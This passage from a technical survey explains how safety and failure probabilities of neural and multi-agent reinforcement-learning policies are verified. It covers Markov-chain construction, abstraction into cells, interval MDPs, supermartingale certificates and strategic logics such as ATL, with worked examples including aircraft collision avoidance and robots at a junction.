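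The taxi follows a few fixed routes, so its chain contains only 3 per cent of the full model's states. The model checker proved that the taxi never runs out of fuel and always completes two jobs. In Collision Avoidance, the chain for the smallest grid keeps 93 per cent of the states but only a quarter of the transitions. On the 10 × 10 grid, Storm ran out of memory on the full model but could check the smaller chain. On the 12 × 12 grid, even the chain was too large for the laptop's 8 GB of memory.

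The chains for Collision Avoidance have exactly 10⁶, 11⁶ and 12⁶ states. This is the number of ways to place three objects on the grid, since each has a row and a column. The policy therefore doesn't rule out any combination of positions, presumably because the obstacles keep moving whatever the agent does.

A moving obstacle increases the number of states as much as another agent does. Adding two moving objects of either kind to the 10 × 10 grid would raise the number of states from 10⁶ to 10¹⁰. Building the chain took about 3 milliseconds per state, so building the larger one at the same speed would take about a year.

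*An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) shows the same growth in a game where agents collect six flags in a building while avoiding cameras. The game has about 15,000 states with one agent and about 820 million with three. These totals are consistent with counting the flags separately from the agents' situations. Each flag is either collected or not, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and dividing 15,000 by 64 leaves about 234 situations for a single agent. The agents share the flags, so with three agents only the 234 is cubed, and 64 × 234³ is about 820 million.

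*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies COOL-MC to a single agent that recommends treatments for patients in intensive care. The full MDP is small enough for Storm or PRISM to check directly. The paper warns that this will not be possible in larger environments and presents building only the reachable part of the MDP as COOL-MC's main advantage. In the table above, this advantage is large for the taxi but small when other objects move independently of the agent, which suggests that it depends on the environment.

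### Partial observation and memory

Partial observation doesn't enlarge the chain if the agents have no memory, because the verifier still has access to the full state. Gross and colleagues (2023) require that the agents' observations together reveal the full state, but the construction works without this condition.

The chain grows when agents use memory to make up for what they can't see, because it needs a separate state for each combination of environment state and memories. If each of two agents remembers its last three observations, and there are ten possible observations, each memory has up to 1,000 possible contents. Each environment state can therefore correspond to up to a million states in the chain. In practice there are fewer, because the agents' observations are related.

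Recurrent networks are harder still, because a network may never return to exactly the same hidden state. If the environment has three possible responses at each step, there can be 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, histories after 20 steps, each with its own hidden state. Without a time limit, the construction may never finish. The 2023 method avoids this problem by accepting only policies that depend on the current observation alone.

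### Teams whose networks go directly into the chain

Gross and colleagues tested their 2023 method on three cooperative problems. In the first, each agent controls a factory machine, and the machines have to finish a set of jobs before a deadline and within a budget, although 10 per cent of operations are delayed. A run ends early if the money runs out, if two machines work on the same job at once, or if an operation takes place in the wrong order. In the second problem, trains have to reach their destinations. The third is the dining philosophers problem, a classic puzzle in which neighbours at a table compete for shared forks.

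The properties are PCTL formulas, which can express requirements that a total reward cannot. Gross and colleagues give the example of the probability that trains arrive in a particular order. They report that their method handles larger systems than methods that build the full model.

They also calculate what happens when an attacker tampers with the agents' observations. The attack adds or subtracts a small amount α from each number in an observation:

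δ(o) = o + α · sign(∇J).

Here J is the loss, a measure of error used in training, and its gradient ∇J gives how the loss changes with each input, so the attack moves every input in the direction that increases the loss. As a defense, each agent can have a denoiser, a second network meant to restore the original observation. Denoisers make mistakes, so they can also do harm when there is no attack. For a given state, the attack, the denoiser and the policy together still produce a definite action, so COOL-MC can build the chain in the same way and compare the team with and without the attack or the denoisers.

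The resulting probabilities are exact for this attack only. Another attack that changes the observations by no more than α may do more damage, especially because this one targets each agent separately and isn't designed to cause a particular combination of mistakes. A bound for all such attacks would have to allow every action that each network could choose for any observation within α of the true one. The 2022 version of COOL-MC could help calculate such a bound, because it accepts "permissive" policies, which allow several actions in a state, and calculates the best and worst probabilities over all the remaining choices. Gross and colleagues used it for taxis whose fuel gauges can't distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. The tool then allows every action that the network would take at any of those levels.

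Gross also puts the networks directly into the model, but for games in which agents take turns. His method handles more than 100 agents, partly because taking turns leaves fewer actions to check. If 100 agents with five actions each move at the same time, there are 5¹⁰⁰ joint actions, but if they take turns, the verifier has only five actions to consider and one network to run in each state. The number of states can also stay small. If 100 agents take turns adding to a shared counter that runs from 0 to 1,000, there are at most 100 × 1,001 states. A hundred robots that each have their own position would have far too many states to check, even if they took turns.

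### Checking an abstraction instead

Hosseini and colleagues cite four papers as work on multi-agent reinforcement learning with neural agents. Two, by Yan and colleagues, study games in which neural networks interpret what the agents perceive, while the verifier computes the strategies. The other two check a simplified model before training and use the result to restrict what the agents learn. None of the four builds the Markov chain of a team's trained policy networks.

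*Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies* (Riley, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) describes two robots that patrol six rooms of a nuclear power plant. They must visit each room at least three times without draining their batteries. One room is highly radioactive, and each visit to it adds between 0.03 and 0.07 to the risk of damage, depending on which hallways the robot uses. The total risk may be at most 0.20. Three visits by the safest route add up to 0.09, which is within the limit, but three by the most dangerous route add up to 0.21, which exceeds it.

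The simplified model records only which room each robot is in and the number of visits to each room, up to three, giving at most 6 × 6 × 4⁶ = 147,456 combinations. The model omits movement within rooms and assumes the worst-case distance when calculating battery use. PRISM searches this model for a policy that meets all the requirements, and the robots then learn in a more realistic simulator, restricted to that policy. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees apply to the simplified model and may fail if it leaves out something important. They describe the robots' Q-learning as storing a value for each state-action pair, so this example has no neural policies to verify. A second paper from the same year, *Utilising Assured Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning within Safety-Critical Scenarios*, also builds its abstractions as PRISM models.

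El Mqirmi and colleagues do use neural networks, in the flag game described above. Their abstraction merges states in which the same basic facts hold, such as which room an agent is in and which flags the team has collected. One abstract action, such as "go to the next room", stands for a sequence of real moves. They prove that the abstract and real games satisfy the same PCTL formulas, provided the formulas contain neither "next" nor a time limit. This restriction is necessary because one abstract step may take five real steps or nine.

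A camera is most likely to catch an agent that walks past in full view and least likely to catch one that stays hidden. El Mqirmi and colleagues therefore built two versions of the abstract game, one with the highest detection probabilities and one with the lowest. They used the first to check the limits on being caught and the second to check the targets for reaching the goal. They generated 1,000 abstract joint policies and checked them with Storm, and only one met all the requirements. During training, a "shield" blocked every move that would have broken this policy. Agents trained without the shield broke it in 61 per cent of episodes.

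The final test measured the trained networks' performance with the shield switched off, using 10,000 simulated games for each of five training runs.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught: limit | below 15% | below 30% | below 30% |
| Caught: abstract policy, worst case | 0% | 29.7% | 17.6% |
| Caught: trained networks, simulated | 0% | 11.8% | 5.2% |
| Reaches goal: abstract policy, best case | 100% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
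| Reaches goal: trained networks, simulated | 98.6% | 87.3% | 87.4% |

The networks met every requirement in these simulations. Agents 2 and 3 were caught far less often than in the worst case, probably because they had learned to stay hidden. But the networks don't follow the abstract policy exactly. Agent 3 was caught in 5.2 per cent of games and reached the goal in 87.4 per cent, so in the other 7.4 per cent it did neither. El Mqirmi and colleagues suggest that the agents had too little practice in games where a teammate had been caught. A proof would be most useful in rare situations like these, but with the shield off, the proof for the abstract policy no longer covers the networks' behaviour.

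The trained networks choose their actions deterministically and have no memory, so in principle the verifier could encode them directly in a Markov chain. Building a chain with all 820 million states would take about a month at the speed of the Collision Avoidance experiment, and the chain would be more than 250 times as large as the one that Storm failed to check. This approach would be feasible only if the trained agents reach a small fraction of those states.

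## How are failure probabilities bounded when states are continuous?

COOL-MC builds its Markov chain by listing every reachable state, but a system with continuous states can have infinitely many. The starting region contributes more to this problem than the length of the run. An agent that starts at one exact position, with two possible outcomes per step, can reach at most 2⁷ = 128 final states in seven steps, which a model checker can handle easily. But an engineer wants a result for every starting angle of a pendulum between, say, −3 and 3 degrees, and each angle has its own chain. Noise drawn from a continuous range also creates infinitely many possible states after a single step.

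Verifiers can group the states into finitely many cells and compute a worst-case failure probability for each cell. Alternatively, they can look for a function that assigns each state a number and whose expected value bounds the probability of failure.

### Why cells bring back non-determinism

Suppose a verifier treats all positions between 2 and 3 metres from a pit as one cell. Below 2.4 metres, the network brakes, but the brakes may fail, and the robot falls in with probability 0.1. Further away, the robot drives on and falls in with probability 0.02. The verifier can't average these values because the model gives no distribution of positions within the cell, so it must use the higher value, 0.1, as the bound for the whole cell.

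Fixing the policy removed all choices from the model, but grouping states into cells reintroduces some. The simplified model is an MDP in which each choice stands for one group of states within a cell. The maximum failure probability over all choices is an upper bound for every state in the cell.

Bacci and Parker built their 2020 method, MOSAIC, on this idea. Their agents have "sticky" actions, meaning that a hardware fault makes each action happen twice with probability 0.2. The algorithm splits a box of initial states until the network chooses the same action throughout each piece. To test a piece, it adds a layer to the network whose output is negative exactly when the network chooses a given action, then computes bounds on that output over the piece. The network chooses the action everywhere in the piece if the upper bound is below zero, and nowhere in it if the lower bound is above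 zero. Otherwise the algorithm halves the piece and tries again. For each resulting piece, it then computes one box containing every state that can follow from taking the action once and another for taking it twice, and continues from those boxes.

The experiments used networks with three layers of 64 neurons on a pendulum and on *Cart Pole*, over seven steps. The pendulum model had up to about 160,000 abstract states, or 225,000 after refinement, and took about 50 minutes. *Cart Pole* had up to 75,000 and took about 30 minutes. For some starting regions of the pendulum, the bound on the failure probability is zero, so those regions are safe over the seven steps. However, seven steps cover only 0.14 seconds in the standard *Cart Pole*, where each step lasts 0.02 seconds.

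### Aircraft with random pilots

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) applies cells to VerticalCAS, the collision-avoidance system that Akintunde and colleagues checked against every listed pilot response. Here each response has a probability. After an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the pilot accelerates upwards at g/3 with probability 0.5, upwards at g/2 with probability 0.3, or the wrong way with probability 0.2. The pilot also responds one second late. The other aircraft has no network and accelerates at −g/8, 0 or g/8 with equal probability, so each step has nine possible outcomes.

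A set-based method would probably classify this system as unsafe. Katz and colleagues point out that once pilots can respond in enough different ways, there is likely to be some sequence of accelerations that causes a collision, and that one such sequence is enough for reachability analysis to classify the system as unsafe, however improbable the sequence is.

As in Julian and Kochenderfer's method, a network verifier finds the set A(c) of advisories possible in each cell c. If outcome i has probability pᵢ, the bound on the failure probability is

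p(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · max p(c′),

where the inner maximum runs over all cells c′ that outcome i can reach from c. The calculation therefore assumes the worst advisory and, for each outcome, the worst next cell.

The inner maximum can cause large errors. Suppose a robot moves right by exactly 0.1 at each step and the cells have width 1. From the cell [0, 1), it can reach any position in [0.1, 1.1), which overlaps the next cell. The model tracks only which cell the robot is in, so it allows the robot to be in [1, 2) after one step and in [2, 3) after two. The robot can therefore move through the model at ten times its real speed. With cells of width 0.2, this falls to twice its real speed.

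MOSAIC avoids this error because it keeps [0.1, 1.1) as a new abstract state instead of fitting it into a grid. However, this means the number of abstract states can multiply at every step.

The table shows how much the cells affect the bound in a simplified version of the aircraft problem, in which the other aircraft starts every calculation with a vertical speed of −90 feet per second. The bound is for encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

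| Cells | Time for model checking | Bound on a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|---|
| 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

Every row uses the same network and pilots, so the whole improvement comes from removing error. The algorithm splits a cell only if the bounds differ greatly between its possible successors or between the possible advisories. A uniform grid at the smallest cell size would need 236 million cells.

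Verifying the full model, in which the other aircraft's vertical speed can vary, took about ten days on nine processor cores. The bound on the failure probability was 0.0605 for all encounters that begin 40 seconds ahead, and 0.0473 if both aircraft start in level flight. These bounds are close to simulation results, so abstraction error probably explains only part of them. Pilot error also contributes, since the pilots accelerate the wrong way a fifth of the time after an alert.

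### Interval MDPs

A random policy creates a further difficulty because it can choose the same action with different probabilities in two states of one cell. An interval MDP handles this by giving each transition a lower and an upper bound instead of an exact probability. The actual probabilities can be any numbers within these bounds that add up to 1.

Take the junction where two robots pass, stay blocked or collide. Let the collision probability lie between 0.0005 and 0.002, and keep the probability of staying blocked at 0.099. The probability of passing then lies between 0.899 and 0.9005. Let v be the current estimate of the probability that blocked robots ever collide. One step of the worst-case calculation, called robust value iteration, works as follows:

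1. Give each outcome its lower bound: 0.0005 for colliding, 0.099 for staying blocked and 0.899 for passing. These add up to 0.9985, which leaves 0.0015 to assign.
2. Assign the remainder to the most dangerous outcome first, up to its upper bound. Here all of it goes to colliding, which rises to 0.002.
3. Compute the new estimate, 0.002 × 1 + 0.099 × v + 0.899 × 0.

Starting from v = 0, the estimates are 0.002, 0.002198 and 0.002218, approaching 0.002/0.901, or about 0.22 per cent. Assigning the remaining probability to passing instead gives the best case, 0.0005/0.901, or about 0.055 per cent. Because the probabilities can differ at every step of the calculation, these bounds also cover a collision risk that varies within its interval during the encounter.

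*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) uses interval MDPs for random policies in deterministic environments. The network gives each action a score, and softmax turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities proportional to e^s₁, e^s₂, …. A MILP with the same kind of ReLU encoding as before finds the lowest and highest score of each action in a cell. If action 1 scores between 0 and 1 and action 2 between −1 and 0, the probability of action 1 is highest for the scores 1 and −1 and lowest for 0 and 0, so it lies between 0.5 and 0.88. The printed formula for the upper bound replaces the other action's lowest score, −1, with 1 minus that score. This must be a slip, because it would give an upper bound of 0.27, which is below the lower bound.

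The algorithm splits a cell until every interval is narrower than a chosen threshold. It can also save time by merging a new cell into an earlier one that contains it. The table shows some of the results for three problems, in which the agent must keep a ball bouncing, avoid hitting a car that drives ahead at constant speed, or keep a pendulum upright.

| Problem | Steps | Cell shape | Interval threshold | Merging | Bound on failure | Time |
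|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | no | 0.006 | 91 min |
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 33 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | yes | 0.078 | 60 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 min |
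| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles | 0.5 | no | 0.057 | 69 min |

The ball's policy is completely safe over 20 steps, yet one configuration gives a bound of 0.63 on its failure probability. For cruise control, the last bound is 0.031, so nearly all of the 0.62 bound is error. A high bound is therefore weak evidence that a policy is dangerous. The step limits in the table are typically the largest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours.

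### A bound from expected values

A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. Verifiers use one to bound the failure probability without following the system step by step. They look for a function V of the state, called a certificate, that meets three conditions:

- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
- V(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x.
- From every safe state x, the expected value of V at the next state is at most V(x).

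If each run stops when it first reaches an unsafe state and keeps the value of V it has there, the average of V over all runs from x₀ starts at V(x₀) and never rises. Let qₙ be the probability that a run has reached an unsafe state within n steps. After n steps, V is at least 1 for those runs and at least 0 for all others, so its average is at least qₙ. Hence qₙ ≤ V(x₀) for every n, and the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is also at most V(x₀).

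At the original junction, let V be 1 for collided, 0 for passed and 0.001/0.901 for blocked. The expected next value from blocked is

0.001 × 1 + 0.099 × 0.001/0.901 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.001/0.901,

so the third condition holds with equality and the bound is the exact collision probability. A value of 0.002 for blocked would also be valid, since the expected next value is then about 0.0012, but the bound would be looser. A value of 0.001 would fail, because the expected next value would be 0.001099.

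The method is more useful with infinitely many states. Suppose a robot's deviation d from its lane is positive, and at each step it halves with probability 3/4 or doubles with probability 1/4. A deviation of 8 or more is unsafe. For V(d) = d/8, the expected next value is

3/4 × d/16 + 1/4 × d/4 = 0.875 × d/8,

which is below V(d) for every d. From d = 1, the probability of ever leaving the lane is therefore at most 1/8. One line of algebra covers every starting position and unlimited time.

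The true probability from d = 1 is 1/27, or about 3.7 per cent, and the curved function (d/8)^1.585 gives exactly this value as its bound. More flexible functions can thus give tighter bounds, which is one reason to use a neural network as the certificate. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) gives a second reason. A formula such as d/8 is non-negative only because d is never negative, and symbolic methods must be given such facts about the reachable states in advance. A network whose output is always non-negative doesn't need them.

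If the risk of failure is constant and never ends, the certificate must be limited to a finite number of steps. When the expected value of V may rise by at most c per step, the same argument bounds the failure probability over n steps by V(x₀) + cn. For example, if robots have a collision risk of 0.001 per step, and V is 0 before a collision and 1 after it, then c is 0.001. The bound for 100 steps is 0.1, close to the true probability of 0.095.

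### Invariants and supermartingales

An inductive invariant is a set of states that no step can leave. At the original junction, it can't contain the blocked state, because one of that state's successors is a collision. In the lane example, it can't contain d = 1, because three doublings in a row lead to d = 8. A supermartingale allows these paths. At the junction, V jumps from 0.0011 to 1 if the robots collide and falls to 0 if they pass, but collisions are so rare that V doesn't increase on average.

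An invariant is the special case where V is 0 on the invariant and 1 everywhere else. No step leaves the invariant, so the expected next value of V from any state inside it is 0, and the bound on the failure probability is 0.

The supermartingale's proof depends on the probabilities of successor states, not only on which successors are possible, as the invariant's proof does. If the deviation in the lane example doubles with probability 0.4 rather than 0.25, the expected value of d/8 rises by 10 per cent per step and the supermartingale's proof fails. The true probability of leaving the lane from d = 1 is then about 30 per cent, well above the old bound.

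### Neural networks as certificates

Žikelić, Lechner, Henzinger and Chatterjee first used neural supermartingales to prove that a system reaches a target region with probability 1, without considering unsafe states on the way. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, add safety. Their certificate proves that with probability at least p, the system reaches the target and avoids all unsafe states before then. It must satisfy these conditions:

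- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every initial state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 at each step.

By the earlier argument, a run becomes unsafe with probability at most 1 − p, because it would have to raise V from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − p). V falls by at least ε per step on average until the run either reaches the target or has a value of at least 1/(1 − p). Since V starts at 1 or less and can't become negative, the expected number of steps until one of these happens is at most 1/ε, so one of them almost surely happens.

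At the junction, let V be 1 in the blocked state, 0 in the passed state and M in the collided state. The expected next value from the blocked state is 0.001M + 0.099, which is below 1 exactly when M is below 901. The certificate can therefore prove any lower bound on the probability of passing safely that is less than 1 − 1/901, or 99.889 per cent. It can't prove that exact value, because the expected decrease would then be zero.

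The hard part of verifying a neural certificate is checking the decrease at infinitely many states. Žikelić and colleagues check it at grid points, then cover the states in between using Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. Suppose the certificate V is 5 at a grid point and its expected next value is 4.7, a decrease of 0.3. If every state is within 0.01 of a grid point and the combined Lipschitz constant of the certificate, policy and environment is 20, the decrease can shrink by at most 0.2 within that distance, so it is at least 0.1 at all states within 0.01 of this grid point.

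A learner and a verifier take turns. The learner trains the policy and the certificate to satisfy the conditions at sampled states. The verifier checks the conditions on the grid. It either accepts the certificate or returns the states where a condition fails, and the learner adds those states to its training data. The verifier also makes the grid finer in later rounds. Both networks have two hidden layers of 128 neurons.

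The table compares the highest probabilities this method proved within three hours with those from the older certificate. The researchers trained the older certificate only for reaching the target, then checked it for safety.

| Problem | Older certificate | Reach-avoid certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance with two obstacles | failed | 90.4% |

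In these runs the policy changed during the search, so the results apply to the final policies, not the ones reinforcement learning had produced. A separate test started with briefly trained policies. With the policy fixed, the method found no certificate for any of the three problems. When it could also adjust the policy, it proved 96.7 per cent for the two-dimensional system and 80.9 per cent for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. The fixed policies may have been unsafe, so this doesn't show that the method is bad at verifying safe ones. But a proof about a particular trained network does require keeping that network fixed during the search.

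### Failure probabilities of one in a million

A guarantee of 93 per cent allows up to seven failures in 100 runs, which is far too many for most safety-critical systems. Higher guarantees are harder to prove because the certificate has to rise from 1 in the initial states to 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe states, which is a million when p = 99.9999 per cent. Such a steep function has a large Lipschitz constant, so the grid must be extremely fine.

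Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. It then has to rise only from 0 to ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. The condition for the decrease becomes

ln E[exp(V(next state))] ≤ V(x) − ε,

and whenever V satisfies the new conditions, exp(V) is a valid certificate of the original kind. In one of their examples, with p = 99.99 per cent, the change allows cells more than 60 times as wide in each dimension. For a two-dimensional system, that would mean at least 3,600 times fewer cells.

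They also compute tighter Lipschitz bounds. The usual method multiplies the largest possible effect of each layer, even if no single input produces them all. For a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, this gives a bound of 10, while their combination of techniques gives 4. The bound of 4 is exact because the output changes by 4 per unit of the first input when only the first hidden neuron is active.

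Badings and colleagues report proofs for probabilities up to 99.9999 per cent. Their learner also updates the policy, so like those of Žikelić and colleagues, these results may apply to a different network from the one supplied.

### Continuous time and unknown parameters

Later certificates cover a wider range of models. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) covers systems that evolve continuously under random noise, including an inverted pendulum with a neural controller, and also proves that the system stays in the target region after reaching it. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a controller and certificate together for such systems. The paper's reason is that existing neural controllers often fail to reach high probabilities, and a failed proof gives engineers little guidance on how to retrain them.

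Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, consider transition probabilities that depend on unknown constants. They treat each constant as an extra part of the state that never changes, so an ordinary certificate for the larger system covers every value of the constant. At the junction, suppose the collision probability c is unknown. The certificate value c/0.901 for blocked works for every c, since c + 0.099c/0.901 = c/0.901. This gives an exact bound for each c, whereas the interval MDP gives one worst-case bound of 0.22 per cent for the whole range. However, the method requires the constant to stay the same throughout a run, and the interval MDP does not. Their algorithms find polynomial certificates for systems with polynomial equations, and their tests use random walks rather than neural agents.

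Certificates now cover a wider range of properties too. Mallik and Žikelić cite several for ω-regular properties, a class that includes requirements such as visiting two offices infinitely often. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) write in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that this class can express everything that LTL can, and more.

### One neural agent or several

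The experiments with cells and with reach-avoid certificates verify one neural policy at a time. When a problem includes a second vehicle, no neural network controls it. The car ahead in the cruise-control problem keeps a constant speed, and the second aircraft in VerticalCAS accelerates at random.

In principle, the methods also cover teams with fixed policies, because a verifier can combine the agents' actions into one joint action, but this can add joint actions that never occur. Suppose two robots share a junction and both observe a number x between 0 and 1. Robot 1 enters only if x is above 0.5, and robot 2 only if it is not, so they never enter together. If the verifier treats the whole range as one cell and checks each network separately, it finds that each robot may enter or wait, and so includes a collision that no value of x can cause. Splitting the cell at 0.5 removes the error,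 but a larger team has more of these boundaries, and the cells have to be split along all of them.

The certificates of Žikelić and colleagues and of Badings and colleagues also require policies whose actions change continuously with the state. This suits a robot that chooses a force, but not agents that pick the highest-scoring of five moves, as in *Simple Spread*, because a small change in state can switch the move they pick. The cell methods of Katz and colleagues and of Bacci and Parker allow such jumps.

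Both approaches still have to cover the state space with cells or grid points, whose number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A uniform grid with 100 points per dimension has 10⁴ points for one agent with a position and a speed, and 10¹² for three such agents. If each agent also has two recurrent layers of eight units, as in the tests by Hosseini and colleagues, its memory adds 16 dimensions, and the grid for all three agents would have 10¹⁰⁸ points.

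## What changes when the other agents choose their own strategies?

Two robots approach each other in a corridor. Each steers to the left or right wall at the same moment, and they collide if they pick the same wall. If both robots have trained policies, a verifier can compute the collision probability from a Markov chain, as COOL-MC does. If only robot 1 belongs to the engineer and robot 2 may do anything, the engineer needs to know what robot 1 can guarantee.

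If robot 1 always goes left or always goes right, robot 2 can choose the same side, and they collide. If robot 1 instead goes left with probability p, the robots avoid each other with probability 1 − p when robot 2 goes left, and p when it goes right. Robot 1 can guarantee only the smaller of these probabilities, which is largest when p = 1/2. Tossing a coin therefore guarantees a safe pass with probability 1/2. No strategy guarantees more, because robot 2 can also toss a coin, and then they collide half the time whatever robot 1 does. Game theorists call 1/2 the value of this game.

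A non-deterministic model cannot express this value because it represents the coin toss as the set {left, right}. A collision remains possible, as it does for either fixed choice.

Papers on games call a policy a strategy. The earlier methods check what happens when agents follow given strategies. The methods in this section determine whether a good strategy exists, and most also compute one. They use trained neural networks mainly for perception. A network turns the state of the environment into a label, such as the cell a car is in, and hand-written rules then determine which actions the agent may take.

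### Strategic ability without probabilities

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) replaces CTL's "on all paths" and "on some path" with statements about groups of agents. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), its extension ATL* is still the dominant specification language for multi-agent verification tools. Two operators matter here, where Γ is a group of agents:

- ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩Xᵏφ means that Γ can make φ true after k steps, whatever the others do.
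- ΓXᵏφ means that Γ cannot prevent φ from being true after k steps, because the others have a suitable reply to each of its actions.

The corridor shows how much depends on who belongs to the group and who moves first.

| Formula | Meaning in the corridor | Holds? |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X safe | Robot 1 has an action that is safe against both of robot 2's actions | no |
| 2X safe | For each action of robot 2, robot 1 has a safe reply | yes |
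| ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩X safe | The robots can avoid a collision together | yes |

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues extended their bounded-CTL method to a bounded version of ATL* in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2020). Each agent has a private state, such as its own speed, and a percept, which a ReLU network computes from the environment. The agent's protocol lists the actions it may take for each combination of private state and percept. At each step, all agents choose permitted actions at once, their private states and the environment change, and the networks compute new percepts. The environment counts as one more agent, so its non-deterministic responses are its actions. Every part of this model has to be piecewise linear.

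The definition of a strategy makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds. Suppose an obstacle stands at the left or right wall, and the robot's network gives the same percept in both cases. Each state has a safe move, so ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩X safe holds in both, but the robot can't tell which move is safe. Akintunde and colleagues call this setting "non-uniform" and take it from the model checker MCMAS. A proof in this setting shows that a good action exists at every point, but the agent may be unable to identify that action using only its own information.

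The number of steps must be limited because an earlier undecidability proof for a single agent applies here too. With the limit, the method is sound and complete, and the complexity bounds are the same as for bounded CTL. The paper leaves open whether plain safety remains coNP-complete when the number of agents can vary. Its single large program lists every joint action, and ten agents with two actions each already have 1,024 joint actions. But a violation involves only one joint action per step, so a list of these actions and the active ReLUs is a short certificate of the violation. Plain safety therefore seems to remain coNP-complete.

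### Why strategies make the programs larger

To check ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X safe in the corridor, the verifier again negates the requirement and looks for a state where robot 2 can cause a collision whichever action robot 1 takes. The MILP contains a copy of the next state for each of robot 1's actions, left and right, and each copy has switches that select robot 2's reply. The solver sets the reply to "left" in the first copy and "right" in the second, so the program is feasible and the requirement fails.

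For fixed policies, negating a safety requirement leaves only "there is" choices, so the program needs no copies of the next state. A strategic requirement combines "there is" with "for all", and negation swaps them, so both remain and copies are still needed. If each of two agents has two actions, the program for ⟨⟨1⟩⟩Xᵏ safe needs 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 copies at depth 3. The alternative, a separate program for each combination of replies, becomes impractical much sooner because it requires 2¹⁴ = 16,384 programs at depth 3 and 2³⁰, over a billion, at depth 4.

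The test case is VerticalCAS with a second set of networks for the other aircraft, which flew level in the single-agent version. Both pilots now receive advisories, and each may choose between two accelerations that the advisory permits. Each aircraft has nine networks, each with seven hidden layers of 45 neurons, so evaluating one network per aircraft involves 630 ReLUs.

Each encounter starts with the aircraft dangerously close, less than 100 feet apart in altitude and 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation. The ownship descends at 5 feet per second while the intruder climbs at the same rate. The tests use four starting regions, each 4 feet wide, centred on relative altitudes of −30, 10, 50 and 90 feet. If neither aircraft accelerated, the relative altitude would rise by 10 feet per second. Starting from 90 feet, they would be more than 100 feet apart within two seconds, but from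 −30 feet the intruder would first have to climb through the ownship's altitude.

Akintunde and colleagues used their tool VENMAS to check two requirements at step k:

- ⟨⟨own⟩⟩Xᵏ safe: the ownship's pilot can ensure a safe altitude difference.
- intXᵏ safe: the intruder's pilot cannot prevent one.

The first requirement implies the second, but the corridor shows that the converse is false. The second lets the ownship's pilot react to an acceleration that the intruder's pilot has already chosen, which real pilots cannot do when they act at the same moment. The first is therefore the better safety requirement, but it covers only intruder pilots who follow their advisories, because the protocol gives the intruder's pilot no other actions.

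### Games with neural perception

Values such as the corridor's one half require a model with probabilities. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) introduced a model with both probabilities and continuous states in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*. In a neuro-symbolic concurrent stochastic game, each agent has finitely many local states, percepts and actions. A neural network classifier produces the percept from the agents' local states and the environment's continuous state. The agents act at the same time, their local states change at random, and the environment moves to its next state.

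In the first version, which is zero-sum, agent 1 tries to maximise a total reward and agent 2 tries to minimise it. There can be more than two agents if they form two opposing teams. With a discount factor β, a reward received after k steps is multiplied by βᵏ.

The networks help make this infinite game solvable because a ReLU classifier divides the space into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with a single percept. A tie-breaking rule assigns points on a boundary to one side. The algorithm has to divide these regions further, because two states with the same percept can have different futures. Suppose a network outputs "near" if a car is less than 1 metre from a wall and "far" otherwise, and the car moves 0.5 metres per step. Cars at 1.2 and 1.8 metres are both "far", but after one step towards the wall, only the first is "near". The algorithm therefore adds a boundary at 1.5 metres.

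Value iteration starts with a value of 0 everywhere and repeats three steps:

1. Split the regions so that, for each joint action, all states in one region lead to the same regions with the same probabilities.
2. Take one state s from each region. For each pair of actions, compute the immediate reward plus β times the expected current value of the next state. Call this number Q(s, a₁, a₂).
3. Write these numbers as a matrix, with a row for each action of agent 1 and a column for each action of agent 2. Solve the matrix game and give its value to the whole region.

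The solution of the matrix game is

V(s) = max over u₁ of min over u₂ of Σ u₁(a₁) · u₂(a₂) · Q(s, a₁, a₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are probability distributions over the agents' actions and the sum runs over all pairs of actions. A linear program finds it.

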